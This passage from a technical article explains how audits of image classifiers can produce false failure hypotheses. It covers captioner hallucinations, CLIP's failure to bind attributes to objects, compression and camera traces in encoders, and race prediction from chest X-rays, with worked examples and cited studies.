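Varma and colleagues then applied the method to real captions. LLaVA-1.5 was 3.1 times as likely to mention a nonexistent handbag when the image contained a bus, and 13.5 times as likely to mention a nonexistent television when it contained a desk. A larger version of the model was 22.2 times as likely to mention a nonexistent television when the image contained a computer monitor. In a sample of 10,000 captions from ShareGPT4V, false mentions of a white tablecloth were 17.2 times as likely when the image contained a table,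 and false mentions of a printer were 121 times as likely when it contained a monitor.

An object detector determined which images contained the trigger, and a vision-language model judged which mentions were false. Symbal also used that model as its scorer, so this check is not independent. However, a person read the captions of all 215 bus images and agreed with the model about false handbags in 96.3% of them.

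### How a false tablecloth becomes a failure hypothesis

Suppose an engineer audits a classifier with captions like those in ShareGPT4V. The rates in this example are invented. Tables appear in 10% of the images, and the classifier errs on 30% of images with a table and 10% of the others. None of the images contains a tablecloth, but the captioner mentions one for 17.2% of images with a table and 1% of those without. The ratio between those last two rates, 17.2, is real.

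Out of 10,000 images, 1,000 contain a table, and 172 of their captions mention a tablecloth. So do 90 of the other 9,000 captions. About 66% of the 262 images with the false word therefore contain a table. If the captioner's mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the classifier's, the error rate on these images is

$$\frac{172 \times 0.30 + 90 \times 0.10}{262} \approx 23.1\%.$$

The classifier errs on 11.7% of the remaining 9,738 images, 828 of which include a table. The audit finds an error rate of 23% "with a tablecloth" and 12% without. This 11.4-point gap would pass the ten-point minimum from the X-ray audit described earlier. No image contains a tablecloth, but the audit does not detect this because it compares captions.

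The result depends mainly on the ratio, which is fortunate because Varma and colleagues give only the ratio for tablecloths. The equation from the section on omission applies here too, with tables as the feature $F$, $p$ as the share of images that contain one, and "tablecloth" as the mention $M$. If $k$ is the ratio between the two rates of false mention, the equation becomes

$$P(\text{error}\mid M)=e_0+(e_1-e_0)\,\frac{pk}{pk+1-p}.$$

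If the captioner invented tablecloths ten times less often in both groups, this error rate would still be 23.1%, but it would be based on only about 26 images. If hallucination were random ($k=1$), the fraction would equal $p$ and the error rate would be the same as for the whole dataset. With the handbags' ratio of 3.1 in place of 17.2, the error rate would be about 15%. With the printers' ratio of 121, it would be nearly 29%, so the false word would predict errors almost as well as the trigger itself.

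More data makes the false hypothesis look stronger. In the tablecloth example, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors with 1,000 images, which an auditor would probably ignore, but it grows to 4.4 with 10,000 images and nearly 14 with 100,000. The classifier does err more on images whose captions contain the word "tablecloth", which is what a significance test checks. The association is real and only the attribute's name is wrong, so a larger sample cannot correct the error.

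In this example, a captioner that reliably mentioned tables would give "table" a gap of 20 points, ranking it above "tablecloth". If the captioner instead mentions a table in only 30% of the images that contain one and in 2% of those that don't, the same rates as in the earlier example of omission, the gap for "table" falls to 11.0 points, slightly below the gap for "tablecloth". Some audits report several keywords. When *CB-SLICE* (2026) used B2T as a baseline, it kept the five highest-scoring keywords for each failure slice, so both words could appear in the result.

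As with the portable X-ray machines, an engineer who suspects that the table is the real cause can compare only images that contain one. The classifier errs on 30% of these whether or not the caption mentions a tablecloth, so the gap disappears. Otherwise, the engineer might collect more photographs of tables with white tablecloths and retrain the classifier on them. This could help, because those photographs contain tables, and the improvement would seem to confirm the wrong explanation.

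### When the classifier misreads the image too

The calculation assumed that, among images with a table and among images without one, the captioner's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. But the two models may misread the same image in the same way.

In another example with invented numbers, the classifier mistakes 120 of 1,000 photographs of computer monitors for televisions. The captioner writes "television" for 60 of those 120, because large wall-mounted screens mislead both models, and for 18 of the other 880. The audit then finds 78 captions that mention a television, and the classifier got 60 of these images wrong, an error rate of 77%. On the remaining 922 images, the error rate is 6.5%. None of the photographs contains a television, but the audit would report that the classifier fails on monitors when a television is also in the picture. This finding sounds plausible, and the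 gap in error rates is far larger than the one for tablecloths.

Dividing the images by another feature would help only if the engineer thought of the right one, such as how the screen is mounted. The captions would not suggest it, since they support the classifier's mistake. How common such cases are depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated, but the encoder results of Hosseini and colleagues suggest that some misreadings begin in the vision encoder, which a captioner and a classifier may share.

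### Asking the captioner again

An easy way to check a caption is to turn each claim in it into a short question for the same model, since models often answer no when asked directly about something they have just invented. Han and colleagues tested how reliable these answers are. In one long caption, LLaVA described a potted plant on the floor. When the researchers asked "Is there a potted plant in the image?", it correctly answered no.

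They then checked 100 such questions by hand for each of two models. When LLaVA-1.5 answered no, it was right 94% of the time about whether an object was present, 80% about attributes and 77% about relations. So a "no" is good evidence against an object but weaker evidence against a colour or a position. The percentages are rough because the 100 questions were divided among three categories and two answers.

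These figures also do not measure how many hallucinations the questions catch. On AMBER's questions about absent objects, LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered "no" 71.5% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT 79.1%, so the questions would miss a fair number of false objects. Harder questions may catch fewer errors. When Saito and colleagues asked models to rate whole sentences, several were poor at spotting the errors in their own captions.

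Some evidence suggests that captions and direct answers fail differently. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, researchers artificially strengthened a model's internal representation of an absent object. In the most effective variant, 87% of the captions mentioned the object. "Yes" answers to the direct question about the object rose from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and they rose about as much when the researchers strengthened an unrelated concept.

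Systematic hallucination is harder to remove, because *SpurLens* already used direct questions to measure its error rates. Hosseini and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. Telling the models to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds made them invent more objects in images with the trigger. For LLaVA, the rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Having the model describe the image before answering reduced false objects but made it miss more real ones. Even naming the strongest trigger in the prompt did not remove the effect.

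An incomplete check can make the tablecloth problem worse. Suppose a follow-up question to the captioner removes nine tenths of the false tablecloth mentions in images without a table, but only half of those in images with one. Of the original 262 mentions, 86 with a table and 9 without would remain. The classifier's error rate on these 95 images would be 28%, up from 23%, and the gap would grow from 11 points to 16, because the check removes a larger share of the images without tables, which had been diluting the tables' effect.

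Counting the denials for each keyword is better. In this example, for 167 of the 262 captions that mentioned a tablecloth, the captioner later denied that there was one, which is reason enough to discard the word. The question should also leave out the original caption. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most easily misled when they had to verify an absent object and the prompt strongly suggested that it was there.

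### Using a different model

An object detector has to mark where an object is, so it cannot add a tablecloth just because the word fits the sentence. In *SpurLens*, people agreed with the detector on 93% of sampled COCO images and 90% of sampled ImageNet images when judging whether a trigger was present. The samples came from the top and bottom of the detector's rankings, where its task is easiest. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may have biases of its own.

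A detector also works only for things it can put a box around. Hosseini and colleagues removed candidates such as "sunlight" for this reason, along with parts of the object itself, such as the screen of a laptop. A detector is therefore good for catching an invented tablecloth, but of little use for catching a false claim that a room is dim or a surface is wet.

The experiments with Symbal compare two more scorers, an image-based one that checks a sentence against the picture and a text-only one that checks it against a second captioner's description of the picture. On photographs, the image-based scorer did better when both used the same language model as judge. Symbal's first guess at the planted statement was right in 92.8% of datasets with the image-based scorer and 82.8% with the text-only one. When a different model grouped the sentences, the text-only figure dropped to 64.2% and the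 image-based figure did not change.

On chest X-rays the order reversed. The medical model MedGemma found the planted statement on the first guess in 26.7% of datasets when it was given the X-rays, and in 51.7% when it was given descriptions by MAIRA-2, a model built to write radiology reports. Varma and colleagues did not isolate the reason, but MAIRA-2 may interpret X-rays better than MedGemma. If so, an auditor should choose the scorer that is most reliable on the kind of image being audited, whether it works from images or text. One version of Symbal identified the false statement in all 60 datasets when the text-only scorer used the radiologists' own reports, but an audit that already has such reports has less need for a captioner.

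## Image-text embeddings that lose track of which attribute belongs to which object

An audit can also skip captions and compare groups of images directly with a list of phrases. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method that both finds failure slices and describes them in words. It has no captioner that could omit or invent a feature, but its descriptions depend on CLIP, and CLIP-type models are poor at tracking which attribute belongs to which object.

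### How Domino finds and names a slice

Domino first turns each validation image into a CLIP vector $z_i$. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group $S_j$ has its own typical vectors, correct labels and predictions. Fitting the model means choosing the groups that maximise

$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

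where $y_i$ is the correct label of image $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the audited model's prediction. If $\gamma$ were zero, the groups would depend only on how similar the images look to CLIP. A larger $\gamma$ favours groups whose images share a label and a prediction, such as waterbirds that the classifier took for landbirds, even if those images look less alike.

To name a slice, Domino averages the vectors of its images and subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class. For a slice of waterbirds in forests, this removes most of what all waterbirds have in common and leaves mainly the forest. Domino then goes through a list of thousands of phrases and returns the one whose text vector $t$ best matches what is left:

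$$\arg\max_{t}\; t\cdot(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}).$$

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings that used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a known slice of the data on which a model did worse because the slice was rare, broke a spurious correlation, or had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

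The accuracy of the names was measured only on photographs and is summarised as 35%. For 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlation slices and 39% of the slices with wrong labels, the top phrase was the slice's exact name or a synonym. For about half of the slices, the right name was among the top ten phrases.

This was an advance in 2022, but the test slices came from object categories and face attributes, so a word or short phrase could name each one. None depended on which of two objects had which attribute.

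### Two descriptions with the same vector

Suppose a text's vector is the sum of its word vectors, leaving out "on" and "a". If "red" is $(1,2)$, "green" is $(2,1)$, "bird" is $(3,1)$ and "branch" is $(1,1)$, then "red bird on a green branch" and "green bird on a red branch" both have the vector $(7,5)$. Any image vector has the same dot product with both phrases, so Domino cannot choose between them. Subtracting the class average doesn't help, because it changes only the image vector.

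*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves a general result about dual encoders, which are models like CLIP that encode images and texts separately. If the text vector depends only on which words a caption contains, two captions that pair the same attributes and objects differently get the same score for any given image. This holds for any image encoder and any vector length.

Real text encoders take word order into account, but their output is fairly close to a sum of one vector per concept. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that such a sum accounted for 83% of the variation in CLIP's text vectors for two-object scenes. Lo measured how far a caption's vector moves when two colours are swapped. In one common version of CLIP, the distance was 0.237, or a cosine of 0.97 between the two captions. An image's scores for the two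 captions can't differ by more than that distance, and will usually differ by much less.

Researchers have been testing for this weakness since 2022, when Winoground paired two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. ARO then tested swapped attributes and relations on a larger scale, and SugarCrepe replaced incorrect captions that a model could identify without seeing the image. CLIP-type models scored near chance on Winoground and ARO. Among SugarCrepe's tests, they did worst on swaps.

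In most earlier benchmarks with two images, the images differed in many ways besides the one being tested. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) instead uses 1,776 pairs of generated images that differ by a single edit, such as the colour of a tin. A model passes if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, and each caption scores higher with its own image. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time, but the best of the 22 dual encoders passed only 13.9% of the time.

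The encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the time when the edit changed the colour of one object, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% of the time when it swapped the colours of two objects. So they can often detect that a colour has changed, but can rarely match a colour to the right object.

A model can get such low scores by rating one caption above the other regardless of the image. If it gives one caption 0.31 and the other 0.30 whichever image it is shown, it fails the test every time. The low scores therefore don't establish a systematic preference for the wrong pairing, which is how Delisle and Perona interpret them. In an audit, the pairing named in the report would then depend on something other than the images.

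Familiarity is one likely influence on which attribute a model assigns to which object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) describes a "concept association bias", in which models that treat an input as an unordered bag of concepts fall back on typical pairings from training. If a classifier fails on red bananas next to yellow apples, such a model may match the slice to "yellow bananas next to red apples", which omits the unusual pairing that may have caused the failure.

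### Can a single vector represent pairings?

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that no CLIP-like model can both recognise objects and bind attributes to them. Their argument begins with an image of a bird and a branch. The image's vector should be close to the vectors for "bird" and "branch" and far from those for all other objects. They show that the best such vector is the sum of the two object vectors, rescaled to length one.

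Next, they assume that making an object red moves its vector slightly towards the text vector for "red", by the same amount $p$ for a bird as for a branch. Green does the same with an amount $q$. If $i(\cdot)$ is an image vector, $t(\cdot)$ a text vector and $\delta$ a small number, a red bird on a green branch has a vector proportional to

$$(1-\delta)\,[\,i(\text{bird})+i(\text{branch})\,]+p\,t(\text{red})+q\,t(\text{green}).$$

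A green bird on a red branch gives exactly the same expression. Kang and colleagues conclude that neither retraining CLIP nor transforming its vectors can solve the problem, and that a model needs more than one vector per image.

The weak point is the first step. To recognise the objects, an image vector only has to score higher with "bird" and "branch" than with absent objects; it doesn't have to be as close as possible to "bird" and "branch". A region of vectors meets this weaker condition, and the vectors for both pairings can lie inside it. Lo constructs a counterexample by placing the two images at different points in the region and each caption at the same point as its image. Each image then scores 1 with its own caption and less than 1 with every other caption. This works for scenes of up to $k$ objects if the vectors have at least $2k$ dimensions, and CLIP's have 512 or more.

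The counterexample shows that suitable vectors exist, but not that a network could learn them. Uselis and colleagues trained small dual encoders from scratch on artificial two-object scenes and tested them on combinations of attributes that were not in the training data. With 125,000 possible combinations, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the share of combinations used in training increased from 30% to 40%. The main experiments used lists of symbols instead of pictures, so they provide little evidence about how hard it is to learn binding from photographs. But they are evidence against the claim that one vector per input can never be enough.

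The encoders that succeeded had learned to multiply. With the word vectors from the earlier example, multiplying "red" and "bird" number by number gives $(3,2)$, and "green" and "branch" give $(2,1)$, which add up to $(5,3)$. Swapping the colors gives $(6,1)+(1,2)=(7,3)$. The two descriptions now have different vectors because each product depends on which words are paired.

CLIP's vectors contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained probes to name the colour or other attribute of a particular object in a two-object scene. On pairings that were not in the training data, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time from image vectors and at least 99% of the time from text vectors. But when CLIP had to match an image to the right caption rather than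 one with the attributes swapped, it was right only 50% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%.

The probe results somewhat overstate how well CLIP binds attributes to objects. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Even so, the image result is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' argument, since no probe could distinguish two scenes if their vectors were identical.

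Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that CLIP encodes pairings differently in images and in text. A dot product compares the two vectors number by number, so it misses information that they store in different directions. The later study by Uselis and colleagues suggests why the encodings differ. They trained networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its objects' attributes. For unseen combinations, the predicted vectors usually contained the right individual attributes, but for images, the right objects could be recovered less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have a separate code for each combination instead of a general rule. If so, the image and text encodings of a combination that was rare in training are unlikely to match, and many failure slices consist of rare combinations.

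### Why web-scale training barely rewards binding

During training, CLIP had to pick each web image's own caption from a large batch, in which the other captions nearly always described something else. The caption for a photograph of a red bird on a green branch might appear alongside captions about kitchens, football matches and cars. A model can pick the right caption by checking which words fit the picture. Matching each colour to its object would help only if another caption paired the same words differently, which almost never happens by chance.

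Lo puts an upper limit on this reward for a simplified form of training that uses one wrong caption at a time. Ignoring the pairings raises the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) by at most 0.69 times the share of wrong captions with the same words as the right one, plus a term that is tiny if other captions are easy to rule out. The 0.69 is the loss from a coin flip between two captions. If the share is one in 100,000, binding lowers the loss by less than 0.00001. Getting every pairing backwards would also raise the loss very little, so training does little to prevent that either.

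This may also explain why the small encoders of Uselis and colleagues learned to bind attributes to objects. Their artificial world had few words, so wrong answers that recombined the right words would have come up much more often than they do on the web.

### What an audit reports instead

Suppose an engineer audits a classifier on 1,000 photographs of birds. The classifier gets 40 of the 100 red birds on green branches wrong, but only 5% of the other photographs, including 5 of the 100 green birds on red branches. CLIP's image vectors contain information about which color belongs to which object, so Domino's clustering may separate the two groups. But CLIP's text vectors for "red bird on a green branch" and "green bird on a red branch" are nearly the same, so the retrieval step may describe both groups as "green bird on a red branch".

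The engineer might then check this description by using CLIP to collect the images that fit it best. If CLIP ignores which color belongs to which object, it returns both groups, which together have an error rate of 22.5%. The hypothesis passes because this rate is well above 5%. But the hypothesis is false, since the classifier errs on green birds on red branches no more often than on the other photographs. New training images of such birds would not fix the problem.

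B2T, the keyword method described earlier, could miss the failure. If every photograph belonged to one of these two groups, the keyword "red bird" would fit the misclassified and correctly classified images equally well. Its score would be close to zero, and B2T would drop it, even if the captioner had described every bird correctly.

The clustering may also fail. Delisle and Perona found an average cosine similarity of 0.986 between the CLIP vectors of an image and its edited version, against 0.609 for two unrelated scenes. Differences in background or lighting could easily affect the clusters more than which attribute belongs to which object. Domino also uses labels and predictions, which helps because the classifier makes different predictions for the two groups, but the slice still lacks a correct name.

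Long descriptions are harder still, even for an embedding designed to bind attributes to objects. Lo shows that in a code that multiplies long random vectors, swapping two attributes in a scene with $k$ objects changes the score by about $2/k$. The change is 1 for two objects but only 0.1 for a busy street with twenty. Nesting, as in "a man holding a bag with a red logo", shrinks the difference faster. If each level combines two parts, every further level halves the difference, and in Lo's simulations with 512 dimensions, only two levels remained detectable. These limits apply to codes built this way, and other encoders might not have them.

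### Spatial relations, counts and negation

Dual encoders also have trouble with spatial relations and counting. Delisle and Perona report that one version of CLIP picked the correct caption 92.2% of the time when the right word was "on", but only 22.3% when it was "under". An audit using that model could easily describe a slice of objects under tables as objects on tables. Kang and colleagues found that six CLIP-type models scored between 46% and 49%, slightly below chance, on questions about the position of objects in COCO photographs. Counting was among the weakest areas in the CompoSET test.

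Kang and colleagues make a separate geometric argument about negation. They require "no bird" to be the text least similar to "bird", so its vector must point in exactly the opposite direction. The same holds for "no car" and "car". But reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "no bird" and "no car" are exactly as similar as "bird" and "car". The negated phrases ought to be more similar, since most pictures fit both.

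This argument also requires "no bird" to be the opposite of "bird" among texts, a requirement that an auditor could drop. To match images with texts, "no bird" only has to score low with pictures of birds. Lo's counterexample does not cover negation, so whether a practical embedding could handle it remains open. The earlier test with captions about missing attributes showed that existing embeddings do not handle it.

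### Transforming the text vectors

If CLIP stores pairings in different directions for images and for text, rotating or stretching the text vectors might align the two. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix $A$ to do this, replacing the usual score $z\cdot t$ between an image vector $z$ and a text vector $t$ with $z\cdot At$. They included captions with swapped attributes in the training data and left CLIP unchanged. On one set of artificial scenes, accuracy at choosing the right caption over the swapped one rose from 58% to 95%.

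The gain on real photographs was smaller. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps rose from 62% to 74% when the matrix was trained on COCO captions, which resemble the test, and to 68% when it was trained on captions from the web. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects, which matters for an audit because a single word is enough to describe many failure slices.

The method may not work on new kinds of images either. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, applied a small transformer, which is much more flexible than a matrix, to CLIP-type vectors for whole images and captions. It did not improve their handling of pairings. They did much better by comparing parts. Their method cuts an image into overlapping crops and a caption into phrases, such as "red bird" and "green branch", and also keeps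 the full caption. It finds the best crop for each piece of text and averages the scores:

$$\text{Sim}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{i}\;v_i\cdot l_j,$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of crop $i$ and $l_j$ the vector of text piece $j$. A crop that contains only the bird has only one object for the colour to belong to, so the encoder no longer has to bind.

The table shows how often two encoders passed the two-image, two-caption test on artificial scenes where the captions differ only in which attribute is paired with which object. Random scores would again pass 16.7% of the time.

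| Swapped property | CLIP, whole image | CLIP, crops | SigLIP 2 (giant), whole image | SigLIP 2 (giant), crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.5% | 76.5% | 6.0% | 96.2% |
| Material | 0.7% | 15.7% | 2.4% | 91.7% |
| Size | 0.2% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Quantity | 3.3% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 19.7% |

Crops work very well for colour but poorly for size and quantity, probably because a crop around one object doesn't show its size relative to the others or how many others there are. An auditor could rescore Domino's top phrases with crops without training anything, as long as the failure depends on something visible within a single crop.

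### Verifiers that read the image and the text together

A model that processes an image and a caption together can use the words "red bird" to locate the bird in the image, so it doesn't have to compress the whole scene into one vector beforehand. *BEiTScore* (2026) tested two versions of such a model on Winoground. Both scored above chance, which many earlier encoder-based models had failed to do, and the larger version beat the CLIP-type scores it was compared with.

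General-purpose vision-language models also read both inputs together, but not all of them reliably match attributes to objects. On 200 of the CompoSET pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, about three times the rate of the best dual encoder. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%, no better than the best dual encoders. Stronger models have appeared since and may score higher, but an auditor should still test a verifier on swapped pairs before relying on it.

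The order of the options also affects accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the image that matched a caption 76.5% of the time when that image came first and 30.0% when it came second. Delisle and Perona therefore asked every question twice, once in each order. A verifier that judges one image at a time would avoid this bias.

A joint model, which reads the image and text together, is too slow for a full search. With 10,000 images and 5,000 phrases, it would have to process 50 million pairs, while CLIP encodes only 15,000 items and comparing them afterwards takes little compute. An audit can use CLIP to produce a short list and a joint model to check it, but the right pairing may not be on the list. For every hypothesis that involves two objects, the auditor should therefore add a version with the attributes swapped. If the verifier finds that the classifier errs on 40% of the red birds on green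 branches and 5% of the green birds on red ones, the engineer knows which photographs to collect.

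## Features that resist description in words

A classifier might fail on photographs saved with a particular compression setting, which no caption would mention, whereas a chest tube or a red bird on a green branch has a name even if an auditor fails to find it. To check whether a description captures a failure slice, an engineer can give it to someone who knows nothing else about the audit and ask them to sort new inputs by whether they fit. The description passes if the audited model errs much more often on the inputs that fit than on the rest.

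The calculation for captions applies here too, with $r$ as the sorter's chance of accepting an input from the slice and $h$ as the chance of accepting any other input. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 images belong to the slice and the audited model errs on 40% of those and 10% of the rest. A sorter who accepts 90 of the 100 and 45 of the other 900 would find a gap of about 20 points instead of the true 30, and a sorter who guesses would find no gap.

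This test would expose some of the false hypotheses described earlier. Nobody could find the invented tablecloths, and people who picked out green birds on red branches would see an ordinary error rate. But the test does not identify causes, so the hypothesis "X-rays from portable machines" would pass.

When a description fails, the engineer can repeat the test with labelled examples in place of the description. The results help to separate four cases:

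| Feature | People sort correctly from a description | People sort correctly from examples | What else can sort the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot see it (mild JPEG compression) | No | No | File data, or a classifier trained on the feature |
| Visible, but without a short name (one person's handwriting) | Poorly | Yes | A classifier trained on examples |
| Nameable, but nobody mentions it (a missing chest tube) | Yes | Usually | A direct question to a vision-language model |
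| The inputs share only the model's response | No | No | The audited model, or a close relative of it |

Better captions or better questions can solve only the case of the missing chest tube. The inputs in the last row hardly count as a failure slice, because "images that the classifier gets wrong" describes them accurately, but no one can use that description to predict anything about a new image without first running the classifier.

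### Traces of the camera and the file

JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, and at mild settings people rarely notice the loss. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 image encoders register such differences. Of these, 24, including CLIP, were trained on images with text, 11 were trained to classify labelled images, and 12 were trained on images alone.

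The researchers saved each ImageNet photograph with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the encoder's vector. Other versions of the experiment varied sharpening, image size and interpolation (the formula that fills in pixels during resizing). Because the settings were random, the classifier could not infer them from a photograph's content.

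Predictions based on the best image-text encoders were more than 80% accurate for compression, sharpening and size, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Encoders trained on images alone generally retained the least information about these changes. People can probably see some of the changes, such as the strongest sharpening, but few would notice the difference between JPEG qualities of 85 and 95.

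Camera data left weaker traces. Ramos and colleagues hid the central 95% of each Flickr photograph, so that the subject could not reveal the camera, and predicted which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. All the image-text encoders exceeded 20% accuracy and some passed 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

To see whether compression affects object recognition, they labelled each test image according to the training images with the most similar vectors. In one arrangement, training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and those of all other classes had different compression. The second reversed this. If the vectors represented only content, accuracy would be the same in both, but for many encoders it changed considerably. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and size, while interpolation mostly made no difference. The image-text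 encoders were the most affected.

These arrangements are extreme, since they require a separate training set for every test image. When Ramos and colleagues assigned compression at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. So the traces reduce accuracy most when they correlate with the class.

A second experiment used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same scene, taken once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner in a collection. An encoder could score almost perfectly when the other photographs in the collection came from the partner's type of camera, but below 85% when they came from the same type as the given photograph.

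An auditor that uses CLIP could group images by how compressed they are without being able to name the group. Domino, for example, describes a group with the closest phrase from a list, and such lists usually describe the content of images. If a group of heavily compressed images included many weddings, the audit might report that the classifier fails on weddings. The choice of encoder also affects whether the group forms at all.

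### Why encoders retain these traces

Encoders could retain camera and file data because these help predict what a picture shows. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured the association between JPEG settings and image classes using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Models trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, but this comparison is weak evidence because the two datasets also differ in size and number of classes.

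Their controlled experiments are more convincing. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, then gave each training image its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. With $p=0$, the trained network's vectors predicted compression hardly better than chance, and worse than those of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. As $p$ rose, the vectors became better at predicting compression, and also at predicting image size, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the experiment had not manipulated.

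Strong correlations between class and compression reduced accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images with the same correlation. This is a serious problem for audits because validation images often come from the same source as the training images. The shortcut then produces correct answers, so an audit that looks for patterns among errors finds little until the classifier is tested on images from another source.

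Similar correlations exist in LAION, the web collection used to train many CLIP-type models. Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million images that still had camera data and sorted their captions into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. The researchers then trained CLIP-type models on three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the correlation between camera data and topic, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. Camera type consistently interfered most with image matching in the models trained on the set with the strongest correlation, and tended to interfere least in those trained on the set with the weakest.

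An engineer can reduce the problem without finding every trace. For one network trained on ordinary ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 points between the two arrangements of compression. Adding a linear layer trained to hide the JPEG setting reduced this difference to 0.8 points. Although the layer had been trained only on compression, it also reduced the effect of image size from 4.2 points to 2.3 and that of camera type from 3.5 to 2.3. Combining the layer with random blurring and colour changes during training reduced the compression effect to 0.3 points, but ordinary accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.5%.

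### Predicting race from X-rays

Compression has a known physical basis, but researchers have argued for years about what the feature is in a well-known medical case. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category rather than a biological one, from X-rays and other scans. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the models reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient from a given group higher than a random patient from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists do no better than chance at this task.

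Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations. Body-mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, disease labels at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. Disease may still contribute more than the labels suggest, because a model trained on data with equal disease distributions reached an AUC of only 0.75.

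The information is also spread across the image. In most cases, the models performed nearly as well on one ninth of an X-ray as on the whole. They still worked well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, even when the radiologists among the researchers could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

Later studies link race prediction to how hospitals take the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affect race prediction and that correcting for them reduces the underdiagnosis of some groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite the patient's position relative to the machine as a major contributor. They also cite a finding that race can be predicted from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their locations.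 For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction was less accurate and did not transfer well between institutions, and attributed the predictions to known differences between the patient groups.

Researchers used *RadDiff*, the radiology version of VisDiff, to try to describe in words the feature that classifiers use to predict race from X-rays. They trained a classifier on X-rays from White, Asian and Black patients, and compared the images it most confidently labelled White with those it most confidently labelled Asian. *RadDiff* associated the White group with particular positions of tubes and implanted devices. Seven of the top ten differences for the Asian group described normal findings, such as "well-expanded lungs". The researchers concluded that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction.

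These descriptions would probably fail the sorting test. Many patients have no implanted device or breathing tube, and "normal findings" cannot separate patients whose X-rays are all normal. Yet the models of Gichoya and colleagues reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 on X-rays labelled as having no findings. *RadDiff* examined a different classifier, which may have relied more on devices, but the paper did not test whether people could use these cues to sort new X-rays. The cues are therefore better understood as differences between the groups than as an explanation of the classifier's predictions.

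A model can encode a patient's race without using it to make a diagnosis. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe on the models' vectors could distinguish Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. Removing the part of the vectors that predicted race linearly lowered the AUC for diagnosing conditions by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure in the same way lowered it by 0.018, although heart failure was harder to predict from the vectors than race was. A more flexible network could still recover race after the removal, so the small drop does not prove that race plays no role.

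The diagnostic AUC still differed between racial groups, by 0.069 on average. An auditor can measure that gap with hospital records even though nobody can see race in the X-rays. The description "X-rays of Black patients" therefore passes the sorting test only if the sorter has the patients' records.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to weaken the signal of race by cropping X-rays to the lungs. They trained models to diagnose disease and then measured how well race could be predicted from the models' vectors. On data from another hospital, cropping lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.593 and left diagnostic performance almost unchanged. On data from the original hospital, cropping did not lower it, so the benefit is modest and may depend on the hospital.

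### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

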